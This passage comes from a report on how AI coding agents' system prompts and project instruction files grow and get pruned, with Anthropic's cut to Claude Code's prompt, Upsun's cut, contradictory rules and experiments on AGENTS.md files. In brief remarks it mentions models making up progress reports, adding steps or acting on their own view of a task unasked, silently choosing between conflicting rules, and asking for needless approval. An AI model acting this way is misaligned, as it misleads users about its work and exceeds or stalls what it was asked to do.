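| 500 to 2,500 tokens | 24.2% | 8 |
| 2,500 to 10,000 tokens | 12.1% | 4 |
| Over 10,000 tokens | 12.1% | 4 |

About half of these agents run on fewer than 400 words of standing instructions. The 2025 average in Lin's audit is about 7,500 tokens, assuming four characters per token, which is longer than the prompts of at least 25 of the 33 agents. Collections of leaked prompts favour well-known products whose prompts somebody took the trouble to extract, so they are a poor guide to the typical agent inside a bank or an insurer.

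Most teams interviewed said they had ended up with long prompts without planning to, as they added guardrails, exceptions, company policies and knowledge of their field. The longest prompts typically belonged to agents that deal with outside customers, where mistakes are more serious and no colleague is there to catch them.

This is the most direct support for the idea that protection and reliability drive growth, but it supports the accumulation explanation equally well, since a guardrail that nobody removes fits both. It also relies on what people recalled, without dated copies of their prompts. Pan and colleagues also say that prompt complexity varies with a system's maturity, but their fuller data show little sign of this, since prompt lengths were broadly similar when they included prototypes and research systems, for a total of 48. If prompts grew steadily between prototype and product,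 including the prototypes should have lowered the lengths, though a sample this small could hide a moderate difference.

Companies put so much in the prompt partly because editing a prompt is easier than training a model further, and a prompt is easier to carry over to a new model. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used models without training them further on their own data. Such training takes a lot of work, and a team may have to repeat it when the provider releases a new model.

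A prompt written for one model doesn't always work well with another. One interviewed team, whose agent helps with software development from start to finish, kept older models running beside newer ones. Its prompts, its tests and the software around the model depended on how particular models behaved, and switching could break the agent's work. Better models therefore may not lead to shorter prompts, because a team has to test a new model to find out which lines it can drop, and running the old model can be cheaper.

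Many companies seem to be in a similar position. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring software. In March 2026, the most common model in those records was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already retired from ChatGPT. Datadog found that teams try new models quickly but are slow to retire old ones.

System prompts made up 69% of all the text that these customers sent to models that month. Datadog added up text across every call, so a system prompt counts again each time an application sends it, and a few busy applications with long prompts can outweigh many small ones. The figure is therefore compatible with a survey in which half of the prompts are short. Datadog's total also combines policies, safety rules and tool guidance, so it doesn't show how much space each one takes up.

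### Contradictory instructions

If people keep adding rules for separate purposes, some of the rules will conflict. Patsakis and colleagues searched their 407 prompts for pairs of instructions that pull in opposite directions:

| Pair of instructions in the same prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Be concise, and be thorough or write at length | 286 |
| Avoid lists, and use lists, tables or similar formatting | 116 |
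| Ask clarifying questions, and do not ask | 85 |
| Follow a safety policy, and allow unrestricted content | 15 |

Patsakis and colleagues point out that these counts don't measure contradictions. A prompt can sensibly ask for short answers in conversation and long ones in reports, and longer prompts are more likely to contain both halves of a pair by chance. To find real conflicts, someone has to read the instructions in context.

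*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) analyzes Claude Code's prompt as of February 2026, when it was 1,490 lines long, including tool instructions. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions. All four concern TodoWrite, a tool the agent uses to keep a task list. The general instructions tell the model to always use it, while the instructions for committing code and opening a pull request say never to use it. Most people would read the narrower rule as an exception to the general one, and a model may well do the same, so these contradictions are probably less harmful than they look.

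Thirteen of the other problems are repetitions. The rule that the agent must read a file before editing it appears in three places with slightly different wording. The versions agree for now, but an engineer who changes one could easily overlook the others. Working from the finished text without its editing history, Mason infers from such patterns that different teams added their own sections and nobody checked the whole. In the history that Paixão and colleagues compiled, makers of coding agents delete nearly as much instruction text as they add, so a prompt can apparently contradict itself even when people prune it often.

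Mason reports that two rules in Gemini CLI's system prompt conflict. One requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call. The other limits output to fewer than three lines and forbids narrating tool use. An agent can hardly follow both on a task that needs several calls. However, Mason assembled this prompt from Google's source code with every optional section switched on, so users may never have received that exact combination.

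*Arbiter* also reports 152 findings by language models that Mason asked to read the prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and note anything interesting. This figure is much weaker evidence. In a correction of October 2026, Mason acknowledged that nobody had recorded whether each finding was right. Claude Code's prompt accounts for 116 of the findings, but it was read ten times, while Codex's was read twice and Gemini CLI's three times. The first reading of each prompt produced 21 findings for Claude Code, 10 for Codex and 12 for Gemini CLI. Claude Code's prompt was about three times as long as either of the others, so its first reading produced fewer findings for its length, although a different model did that reading.

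Experiments have produced mixed results on whether contradictions change what a model does. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a literature review, cites studies in which outputs became significantly less stable as guidelines multiplied or conflicted. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) kept the number of instructions at eight and raised the number of conflicts among them from one to three. In each of three model families, the effect on which instructions the models chose was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate for one family was a fall of about 9%, so the experiment doesn't rule out a real decline.

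A model may finish a task without telling the user that it had to choose between two rules. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas to adopt, with no indication of which took priority. The models acknowledged the conflict when asked directly, but during tasks they often didn't mention it and frequently favoured one persona. In such cases the product's maker has unintentionally delegated a decision to the model. Models do sometimes report the problem. In one trial from *Position, Role or Label?*, Qwen3.5-27B listed five incompatible instructions on how to retrain a system, then said it would follow the user's.

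## Anthropic's removal of most of Claude Code's system prompt

Anthropic found such contradictions when it read records of its own staff using Claude Code. One request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the skills and the user's message had different authors. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

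Anthropic's removal of most of Claude Code's system prompt is the strongest counterexample to the idea that prompts for agents keep growing. It also partly tests the explanation that long prompts make up for a model's weak judgement.

### When the cut happened, and for which models

Users had a shorter prompt about two months before the announcement. According to its release notes, Claude Code 2.1.154 made a "lean system prompt" the default for all models except the smaller, cheaper Haiku and Sonnet models and Opus 4.7 and earlier. Classmethod (2026) described the change on 29 May. The release notes don't give the size of the cut, so some of the 80% may have come later.

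*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) is an interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who wrote the July announcement. They said that the cut also covered Opus 4.8 and that each model now has its own system prompt. Only Anthropic's most capable models get the short version, and older models still get the full text.

Release 2.1.154 was also the first to support Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) made the default model that week on several subscription plans and for developers who use its API. The same release introduced workflows, the feature behind the Workflow tool and its very long description (which Wu thinks Claude wrote). Someone who updated Claude Code could therefore get a new model, a shorter prompt and a large new tool at once, and could not have told from ordinary use which one had changed the results.

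### The rule on code comments

Comments are notes that help people read a program and that the computer ignores. Claude Code's old system prompt told the model to "default to writing no comments" and limited any comment to one short line.

Anthropic explains the old rule about code comments as a trade-off. Older models often wrote incorrect comments without it, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would be wrong for a smaller set of requests, where users wanted documentation or complicated code needed a long explanation. Newer models handle comments well without the rule, so it had little remaining benefit but was still wrong for those requests. It could also conflict with what a user or a skill asked for. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder to do so.

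Under the new rule, the model should write code that reads like the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

The old rule on comments was 19 words long and the new one is 15, so the rewording barely shortened the prompt. The main change is that the people who wrote a project's existing code now set its commenting policy by example, whereas Anthropic used to set one policy for every project. The model has to use its own judgment mainly where there is little code to imitate, as in a new project.

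A softer rule can be longer than the strict one it replaces. Wu's example was an instruction to always verify changes to a program's user interface, which was a nuisance when someone only wanted a few words on a page changed. The replacement instruction is to run the application after larger changes, because testing the server alone rarely shows what a user will experience. Wu was not satisfied with that version either, because it doesn't define a large change. Willison (2026) drew a simpler lesson from the conversation, which was to tell Fable to use its own judgement about when to write tests.

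Anthropic had loosened the prompt before. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* shows that the September 2025 release, which came with Sonnet 4.5, dropped an outright ban on code comments. It also replaced an order to answer in fewer than four lines with a remark that concise answers are generally that short. The ban on comments apparently came back later in a milder form, which Anthropic has now replaced.

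The same release made the rules for Git stricter. The old passage on Git had one rule, against changing Git's settings. The new one had seven, including bans on destructive commands and on overwriting the main copy of a project's history. Anthropic gave the model more freedom over style but less over actions that are hard to undo.

### Where the text went

Anthropic deleted some of the text outright, including prohibitions and examples. Shihipar said that models from around the time of Opus 4 needed many examples, but that newer models did better without them because they could come up with more than the examples showed. The format of a tool's arguments can partly replace examples. Claude Code's task-list tool accepts only three statuses (pending, in progress and completed), and those names suggest how to use it.

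Anthropic used to include its advice on tools twice because earlier models sometimes needed an instruction repeated, or were more likely to follow one near the end of the context window. It now keeps that advice only in the tool descriptions.

Anthropic moved detailed instructions on code review and verifying work into skills, which the model reads when a task calls for them. So in sessions that use these skills, the total amount of instruction falls by less than the system prompt does.

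Automatic memory differs because it mainly replaced text that users had saved. They used to press the # key to add a line to their CLAUDE.md file, but Claude now saves what seems relevant by itself. Anthropic has to use some of the prompt to explain this to the model.

Paixão and colleagues measured the result from outside Anthropic. Directives, which tell the model what to do, fell from 85% of Claude Code's instruction text in April 2026 to 54% after release 2.1.154. The other four agents showed no similar fall, and directives still made up 84% to 87% of their instruction text in August. The table compares a typical Claude Code release with the last one in the study.

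| Subject of the text | Share of instruction text, median release | Share, latest release (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When and how to use tools | 26.7% | 3.5% |
| How to communicate with the user | 25.8% | 13.8% |
| How to analyze, change and check code | 12.0% | 1.1% |
| Which tasks to do, and how independently | 11.6% | 17.0% |
| Permissions and hard-to-undo operations | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| How to use memory | 1.5% | 10.9% |
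| Lists of available skills, subagents or tools | None | 37.4% |

Only 1.1% of the instruction text in the latest release is still advice on programming. The text is at most about 16,700 characters long, so that advice takes up fewer than 200 characters, and the new rule about matching the surrounding code is 94. Much of the remaining text is instructions on memory and lists of skills, as one would expect if Anthropic moved detail out of the prompt and left a list of where to find it.

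The 80% figure is harder to confirm. If everything except the directives had stayed the same length, the fall in their share from 85% to 54% would mean that they shrank by about 79%. But if the lists of skills grew over the same months, the directives shrank by less. In March, when one release briefly held back most tool definitions, Claude Code's whole request was 20,380 characters long, so the system prompt must have been shorter than that. In August the system prompt was 9,517 characters long, so it shrank by at most 53% between the two captures.

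Both figures could be right. The prompt may have grown between March and the cut, or again afterward. Anthropic may also have counted sections that appear only in interactive sessions, which Paixão and colleagues did not run. Since Anthropic published no lengths, outsiders can't tell.

In the researchers' setup, the request as a whole, with full tool definitions, was less than 5% shorter in August than in early March.

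Some controls on the agent are also outside the prompt. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate Claude Sonnet model checks tool calls against the conversation. If a user has written "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes, the second model can block the upload. Wu said that almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode, though it doesn't catch everything. Anthropic has not said whether auto mode made any of the deleted rules unnecessary.

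### What "no measurable loss" covers

When Willison asked, Wu said the team couldn't be completely confident that a change to the system prompt improved the product. The team runs a set of outside evaluations and a larger set of its own, mainly to make sure that performance doesn't get worse. Most of these evaluations measure capability by giving the model a complete task definition and all the code, then checking whether it makes the right decisions, fixes the bugs and passes the tests.

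Such evaluations can easily miss what the deleted rules were for. A program passes its tests whether it has too many comments or too few. When a task is fully defined, the model rarely has to guess how far to go, but users often leave that open. Anthropic has also begun to write evaluations of behaviour, such as whether Claude stops after two of five parts to ask if it should continue. Wu said these do not yet cover everything.

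Anthropic did not publish the scores or say how small a loss its evaluations could detect. Its claim is still plausible, partly because OpenAI found something similar. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests and reduced total tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI describes these ranges as directional and advises developers to remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, rerunning the same tests each time.

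### Upsun's repetition of the cut

The cloud company Upsun tried the same thing on the code review agent in Dispatch, one of its products. According to Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code*, the company cut about 80% of the agent's system prompt with no change in quality. Reviews cost less than half as much and were about 25% faster. The main tests before and after the cut used the same model, Claude Opus 5, so a better model can't explain the result.

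However, Upsun also removed four subagents. Each had separately read the same files to review the same code change for a different concern, such as security or correctness. Upsun replaced them with a single reviewer prompted to search aggressively for defects and report everything it finds.

The cost of running all the test cases fell 65%, from roughly $20 to $7. If the four reviewers had cost about the same each, replacing them with one would have cut the cost of reviewing by 75% without any change to the prompt, so the savings are weak evidence about prompt length. The finding on quality is more useful because it suggests that neither the deleted text nor the extra reviewers had been adding much.

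That finding rests on 25 test cases written by hand. At first the shorter prompt failed some cases that the old one had passed. Upsun decided that five of these failures were false alarms and removed the cases, because the old prompt had passed them only thanks to a phrase that happened to match. Someone had probably added such phrases to fix failed tests. The old prompt had become overfitted, meaning it suited the test cases better than the real work.

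This is a good reason to remove a case, but the company decided after it knew which prompt had failed, and it was testing its own product. Each case in a set this small is also worth at least four percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest loss. Upsun acknowledges that a dedicated security reviewer might do better where security is the main purpose.

A narrow rule caused another of Upsun's agents, which looks for performance problems, to discard a problem it had found instead of reporting it. Someone had added the rule for an unrelated case and never removed it. Upsun also compared two prompts for this agent. One listed the checks in order, while the other gave the locations of the logs and measurements and left the agent to work out how to find the cause. The second worked much better, though Upsun gives no figures.

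### Did the old prompt make up for weak judgement?

Within the limits of their tests, Anthropic's cut and Upsun's both fit the prediction that a stronger model makes such rules unnecessary.

Weaker models should also need the longer prompt. Anthropic still sends the full text to older models, so it apparently thinks they do, but it has not published results for those models with the short prompt. If they did equally well with it, the deleted text would have been useless all along, and the new models' judgement would not explain why it could be removed. Willison asked whether Fable and Opus could write more detailed prompts for Haiku to allow for its weaker judgement. Wu replied that the team had not been able to test this and had no hard data.

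Some of the deleted text was probably useless or harmful. The Claude Code team reviewed its instructions and found some that were true only about 90% of the time. Because the prompt goes out with every request, such a rule misleads the model in the other 10%, however good its judgement is. The lines that Upsun's developers had added to pass particular tests are a clearer case of accumulation. Upsun also found that a model asked to shorten a prompt tends to add another special case instead, so having agents maintain their own prompts may make the accumulation worse.

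*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* suggests that Anthropic could drop several instructions in 2025, including one to run standard checks on the code, because it had trained the new model to behave that way without them. If so, the model had acquired a habit, which is not quite the same as judgement, and it would still be following Anthropic's rule, though users could no longer read it. Only a model's maker can shorten a prompt this way. Companies such as Upsun have to test a new model to find out which habits it has.

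Weak judgement therefore explains part of the old system prompt, especially its procedures and style rules, but much less of the whole request, which mostly describes tools.

### Current advice from Anthropic and OpenAI

Much of the companies' advice for newer models is to say less, but the same guides also list things to spell out, which suggests that better judgement doesn't simply remove the need for instructions. Anthropic has separate pages of advice for nine models or pairs of models. The table draws on three of them (*Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, *Prompting Claude Opus 5* and *Prompting Claude Fable 5*) and on OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2*.

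| Model | What developers can leave out or reconsider | What they may need to spell out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Orders to give regular progress updates | How widely an instruction applies |
| Claude Opus 5 | Orders to verify or double-check work | The limits of a narrow task, and when to use subagents |
| Claude Fable 5 | Lists of unwanted habits, and overly prescriptive old skills | Actions it must not take unasked, and the reason for a request |
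| GPT-5.6 | Repeated instructions, and procedure for every step | Hard limits, success criteria, and when to ask for approval |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear or conflicting guidance in skills and other files | When it may act without asking, and how much to test |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | "Be concise" | The project's conventions, and decisions that need the user |

The advice to say less applies to repetition and procedure. Opus 5 checks its own work without being told, so telling it to verify makes it check too much. Anthropic says removing such instructions saves tokens without reducing quality. For Fable 5, a short request for brevity works as well as a list of every wordy habit to avoid. OpenAI warns that repeating "ask first" to GPT-5.6 can make it request approval for safe, expected actions.

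This advice doesn't apply equally to every model. Anthropic tells developers to include explicit instructions to self-check when Fable 5 works on long tasks, but to remove such instructions for Opus 5. Shihipar wrote in July that examples confine the newest models, but Anthropic still recommends them in its general guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, as "one of the most reliable ways to steer" format, tone and structure. Both may be right, because an example narrows what the model considers. That helps when someone wants a particular format but hurts when they want the model to find its own solution.

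Opus 4.8 receives the shortened system prompt, yet it reads instructions more literally. According to Anthropic, it "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", particularly at lower effort settings, which limit how much work the model does. A user who wants the same formatting throughout a document should ask for it in every section.

Many older code review prompts tell the model to report only serious problems. Opus 4.8 follows that instruction more faithfully than earlier models, so it may investigate just as thoroughly, find the bugs, and then leave out those it considers minor. The number of reported bugs can fall even though the model has become better at finding them. Anthropic suggests asking for every finding, with an estimate of its severity, and filtering the list afterward. That prompt is longer and more exact than "be conservative". Anthropic gives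 similar advice for Opus 5.

A second reason to delete old rules, unrelated to judgement, is that a badly worded rule does more harm when the model obeys it more closely. For the same reason, the remaining instructions are worth writing more carefully, which does not always make them shorter.

Stronger models also have faults that require new instructions. Opus 5 may add steps that nobody requested, or act on its own view of what the task should be. Anthropic says that Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email or makes backup copies of code unasked. It also recommends telling Fable 5 to check each claim in a progress report against the output of its tools. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction, only a few sentences long, nearly eliminated made-up status reports. Weak judgement is therefore still a reason to write instructions, even for one of the company's most capable models, though the mistakes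 are different.

Some new text restricts the agent no matter how good its judgement is. For agents that handle payments, account numbers or financial records, Anthropic recommends adding a block of about 270 words and asks developers to copy it exactly. The block forbids Claude to send any payment, "even when a person says they have checked and approved it". Developers whose agents are meant to make payments should leave out that part and have a person approve each payment. Anthropic also warns that the block guides the model but doesn't enforce anything.

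Larger tasks are another reason to say more. *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published less than three weeks before the announcement of the cut, describes a gap between what a user tells Claude and the actual conditions of the work. Whenever Claude meets something in that gap, it has to guess what the user wants, and larger tasks contain more of these unknowns. Anthropic therefore recommends giving Opus 5 the complete task specification at the start. Neither an empty system prompt nor a long one would help, because Anthropic can't know in advance what a particular user wants.

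OpenAI's advice for GPT-6 Astra likewise supports both adding instructions and removing them. The model is more likely than its predecessors to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so developers who want it to carry on have to say what it may do without asking. OpenAI offers eleven sample passages for adjusting the model's behaviour. It says the model is better at following long instructions but can be more sensitive to other text in its context. An unclear or contradictory line in a skill may make it stop work early, so OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit their skills and other files, such as AGENTS.md, for instructions that could influence the model.

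## Project instruction files and why they keep growing

OpenAI can advise developers to audit their AGENTS.md files but can't do it for them, because each software team writes its own file and keeps it with its code. A company that shortens its system prompt can rerun its evaluations to check whether performance dropped. Most teams probably have no such tests for their instruction files, so they have little way of knowing which lines still matter.

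*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. The median project with such files had 818 words of instructions, and one in ten had more than 3,000. On average, 53% of the statements in the files were rules and 30% described the project. The rest were references, such as commands and pointers to other documents.

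### Writing and loading the file

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), when a session starts, the harness combines the CLAUDE.md files it finds between the top of the computer's file system and the working folder. It loads files from subfolders only when the agent reads something they apply to. After the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, it rereads the main file from disk. A correction that the user only typed into the chat may be lost, which is a good reason to add it to the file.

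The harness doesn't enforce any of this text, which may repeat or contradict the maker's own instructions, as Paixão and colleagues point out.

A team can write the instruction file or have the agent draft it with a command such as /init. Some software also inserts its own paragraphs. Zarzycki found that a third of projects' instructions showed signs of a generator, an inserted block, text shared with other projects, or an AI tool's involvement in creating the file. Overall, 82% of the projects' instructions changed after the first version.

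Anthropic advises users to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something it should have known. Suppose that the company with the login fault starts its file in October with three lines:

A project instruction file might tell an agent to start the program with "make run", indent with four spaces, and keep the old login system working until March because hospital customers have a contract for it.

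Over the winter, the team adds a line after each failure.

| Month | What went wrong | Line added |
|---|---|---|
| November | The agent ran the full test suite after every edit, at 20 minutes a time | "Never run the full test suite. Test only the files you changed." |
| January | The agent installed a new library to format one date | "Do not add libraries without asking." |
| February | The agent reported a fix as finished while a test was failing | "Run every test before you say you are done." |

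By July the contract has ended, faster machines run the full test suite in two minutes, and a new model reports failing tests without a reminder. All six lines are still in the file. The November and February rules contradict each other, and an agent that follows the first may miss faults that the full suite would catch in two minutes. Only the line about the old login system gives a reason, so it is the only one a newcomer could safely delete without asking around.

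### How much the files grow

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects. The median length was 485 words for Claude Code files, 535 for GitHub Copilot and about 336 for Codex. The higher median in Zarzycki's census isn't evidence of growth since then, because the census covered much more popular projects and counted a project's two files together.

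The edits are better evidence of growth. Depending on the agent, between 59% and 67% of the files changed in more than one commit. The median edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median number of deleted words was below 15 for every agent. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also read 100 later edits, of which 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and 19 removed some. The edits usually came about a day or more apart, so teams were probably writing rules as they ran into problems rather than tuning a prompt in one sitting.

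In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects from the same collection. A program split each version of a file into single instructions and matched them with those in the previous version, allowing for small changes in wording. The number of instructions in a file rose by 226% on average. Excluding mass rewrites, each commit added 4.7 more instructions than it removed. The median file ended with 39 instructions.

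That average overstates growth in a typical project. The median file with more than one version gained only about 19%, so a minority of fast-growing files must account for much of the 226%. Of the projects with several versions, 64% gained instructions and 27% lost them. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which most rule files for Cursor, another coding tool, did not change after they were introduced.

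Chakrabarti's counts also show what became of the 247,694 instructions.

| Fate of the instruction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted individually or in small groups | 40,355 | 16% |
| Removed in a rewrite that cut at least three-quarters of the file's instructions | 84,233 | 34% |
| Moved to a neighbouring file | 682 | Under 1% |
| No removal recorded | 122,424 | 49% |

Projects did remove instructions, about half as many as they added, but mostly in bulk. The makers of coding agents came much closer to removing as much of their own instruction text as they added.

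The typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Chakrabarti reports that files then grew by 4.8% per commit, up from 2.8% before. But the first rewrite had cut the median file by 73%, so the higher rate still meant fewer new instructions per commit. Ten commits later, the median file was still 61% shorter than before the rewrite.

### Why a rule outlasts its purpose

The accumulation explanation has four steps, starting with a visible failure that is easy to respond to. Someone who has just watched the agent install an unwanted library can add one more sentence to the instruction file with almost no effort. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey by Cai and colleagues in which 78% of developers reported changing rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

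Deleting a rule is less attractive, because nobody notices if it goes well, and the old failure may return weeks later in somebody else's work if it goes badly. Deletions are also harder to test than they look, because rules overlap. When two rules prevent the same mistake, removing either one appears harmless, but removing both brings the mistake back. To be certain, a team would have to test every combination of rules, and a file with 39 rules has about 550 billion combinations. No team needs that much certainty, but even a rough check takes far more effort than writing the rule did.

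Recording the reason for an instruction would make most of this testing unnecessary. Zarzycki found that 74% of directives give no reason and that only 11% of projects cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and "so that" and found them in 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki found reasons more often mainly because that study used language models to recognise them, however they were phrased.

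Chakrabarti argues that maintainers forget the missing reasons, and calls the result "catastrophic remembering". In the proposed model, a maintainer deletes a rule only if it is superfluous and the reason for it is still recoverable. The chance of deletion at the next commit is then roughly

*h(a) = s · e^(−ba)*

where *a* is the rule's age in commits, *s* is the chance that the rule is superfluous, and the last factor is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason. The best fit has *s* = 0.072 and *b* = 0.222, so the chance of deletion halves about every three commits. Chances that shrink this quickly add up to a limited total. About a quarter of rules eventually get deleted and the other three-quarters never do. A team that adds four rules per commit would keep three of them, and the file would grow by three rules per commit until somebody rewrote it.

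The risk of deletion would also fall with age if teams quickly removed their bad rules and kept the good ones. Chakrabarti tested a version of that explanation, and it fitted the data worse. Authors also deleted their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people did, as one would expect if they remember why they wrote them. But people may be reluctant to delete a colleague's rule, and the edit histories don't show what anyone remembered.

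Chakrabarti tested the idea more directly by having one language model maintain a prompt for another, whose answers had to meet hidden requirements, such as an exact number of paragraphs. The maintainer received only vague complaints. In one condition, it could attach a comment to each instruction recording the failure that led to it, and the harness removed these comments before the second model read the prompt. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments had about three times as many instructions as the reference prompt, while prompts with comments had only 1.4% more than the reference. The answers met 44% of the hidden requirements with either kind of prompt.

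These tasks needed only two or three instructions, so the result may not apply to a file with dozens. In a shorter run, comments borrowed from unrelated tasks kept prompts just as short, but the answers met fewer requirements. Any comments may encourage a maintainer to delete, but accurate ones help it choose what to delete.

Using a stronger model to maintain the prompts did not keep them shorter. Without comments, Claude Opus 5 ended with 6.7 times as many instructions as the reference, while the much smaller Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times as many. Chakrabarti ran this comparison only once, but the result fits Upsun's experience that a model asked to shorten a prompt tends to add to it.

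Finally, a rule can become obsolete without anyone noticing. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures in one personal collection of notes and small programs, then replayed five of them on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those, the failure did not occur even without the fix. Until then, nothing had shown that these fixes were unnecessary, and the collection had no routine for removing them.

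The test was very small, and only one of the three cases involved removing a written rule. A better model may not be the whole explanation, because some rules may never have worked. A rule against overestimating how long a job would take had no effect on the older Sonnet 4.5. Facts also go out of date. Stale documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 failures, and Sonnet 5.5's audits of the collection found, on average, only half of the stale statements that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi already knew about.

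### Whether the files help

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents real tasks with and without an instruction file, then ran tests on the resulting code. For 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no such file, they compared using no file with using one that the agent generated with its maker's recommended command. For another 138 tasks, from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied a file, they also tested the developers' file.

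| Model and agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini in Codex | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On the 138 tasks, generated files lowered the share solved by about two percentage points on average, while developers' files raised it by 2.4. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference of about four points between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). On the other 300 tasks, generated files lowered the share solved by only half a point.

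Generated instruction files raised the cost of running the models by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. The agents did follow instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Many instruction files contain overviews of a project's structure, but these did not help the agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

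Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that these files saved time and output tokens. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and median output tokens fell by 17%. The median total barely changed, because most tokens were input. Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct, though they checked the results of 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

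In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects. The agents attempted each task three times in each of three conditions: without an instruction file, with the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, and with a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53% of runs without a file and 56% in both other conditions. Codex passed 59% without a file, 57% with AGENTS.md and 53% with the topic pages.

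None of these differences is distinguishable from chance, and the experiment would probably have missed a moderate benefit. Khatri calculates that it would have detected even an improvement of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. The near misses, in which an agent failed between one and four tests, are more informative. Khatri attributes them to mistakes in design or reasoning, rather than to missing facts about the project that a file could have supplied.

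### Why the studies disagree

Gloaguen and Khatri both found no clear effect on success, and Lulla did not measure it. The studies conflict on effort, most sharply for two closely related models. With developers' files, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens in Gloaguen's experiment, whereas GPT-5.2-Codex produced fewer output tokens in Lulla's.

Khatri suggests that Lulla's savings are a mechanical effect of adding text to a prompt, but a longer prompt doesn't by itself make a model write less or finish sooner. Khatri also suggests that the earlier studies used agents from different families, and that different tasks are difficult for each family. This rests partly on a mistake, because Gloaguen's team tested models from OpenAI and Alibaba as well as Anthropic's.

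The content of the files may matter more. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the sections on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on one set of tasks and 16% on the other, and its success rate did not change significantly. Instructions to run extra checks add work, but a file can also save work by including information the agent would otherwise have to find. Lulla's team included only files that covered a project's conventions, architecture and purpose, and only changes of up to 100 lines. That selection may have favoured files that save work, but no experiment has tested this directly.

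Who wrote the file matters for a similar reason. An agent that generates a file from the code mostly repeats what it could read there anyway, while a developer can add things the code does not show, such as the hospital contract. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether generated files were redundant by deleting the projects' other documentation before the agents began work. Generated files then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' own. Comparing the two kinds of file is becoming harder because many files now combine generated text with later human edits.

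A single fact in an instruction file can save an agent time. In one project in Khatri's study, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the whole file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 times without it, and its average running time was 23% lower. This comparison covers only a handful of tasks, and Codex was no faster with the warning. Still, the warning told the agent something it could otherwise learn only by waiting, whereas general advice to test thoroughly provides no such fact and tends to add work.

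The experiments probably understate the value of the files for two reasons. Gloaguen and Lulla both used language models to write detailed task descriptions, which left less for a file to explain. Tests also can't check for most of a team's preferences. Zarzycki found that 37% of files with rules on commit messages require a particular standard format. An agent that follows such a rule saves a reviewer some trouble but doesn't pass more tests.

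Bulk deletion can lose preferences of this kind. Chakrabarti compared instruction files from 11 projects before and after their maintainers rewrote them, using language models to judge how well an agent's work met the projects' instructions. The rewrites cut about 75% of the instructions, and the share that the agent satisfied fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. When a model pruned the old files using reasons reconstructed from their histories, it cut only 17% of the instructions, and the share satisfied was 44.2%.

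These results suggest why a file with too many rules can go uncut for so long. Gloaguen and colleagues found no relation between a file's length and success, so a team that keeps too many rules may notice only a somewhat higher bill, while one that cuts too many may soon see old mistakes return. In Chakrabarti's histories, 60% of the instructions that people added back had been removed in a rewrite.

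## What users type and what the model receives

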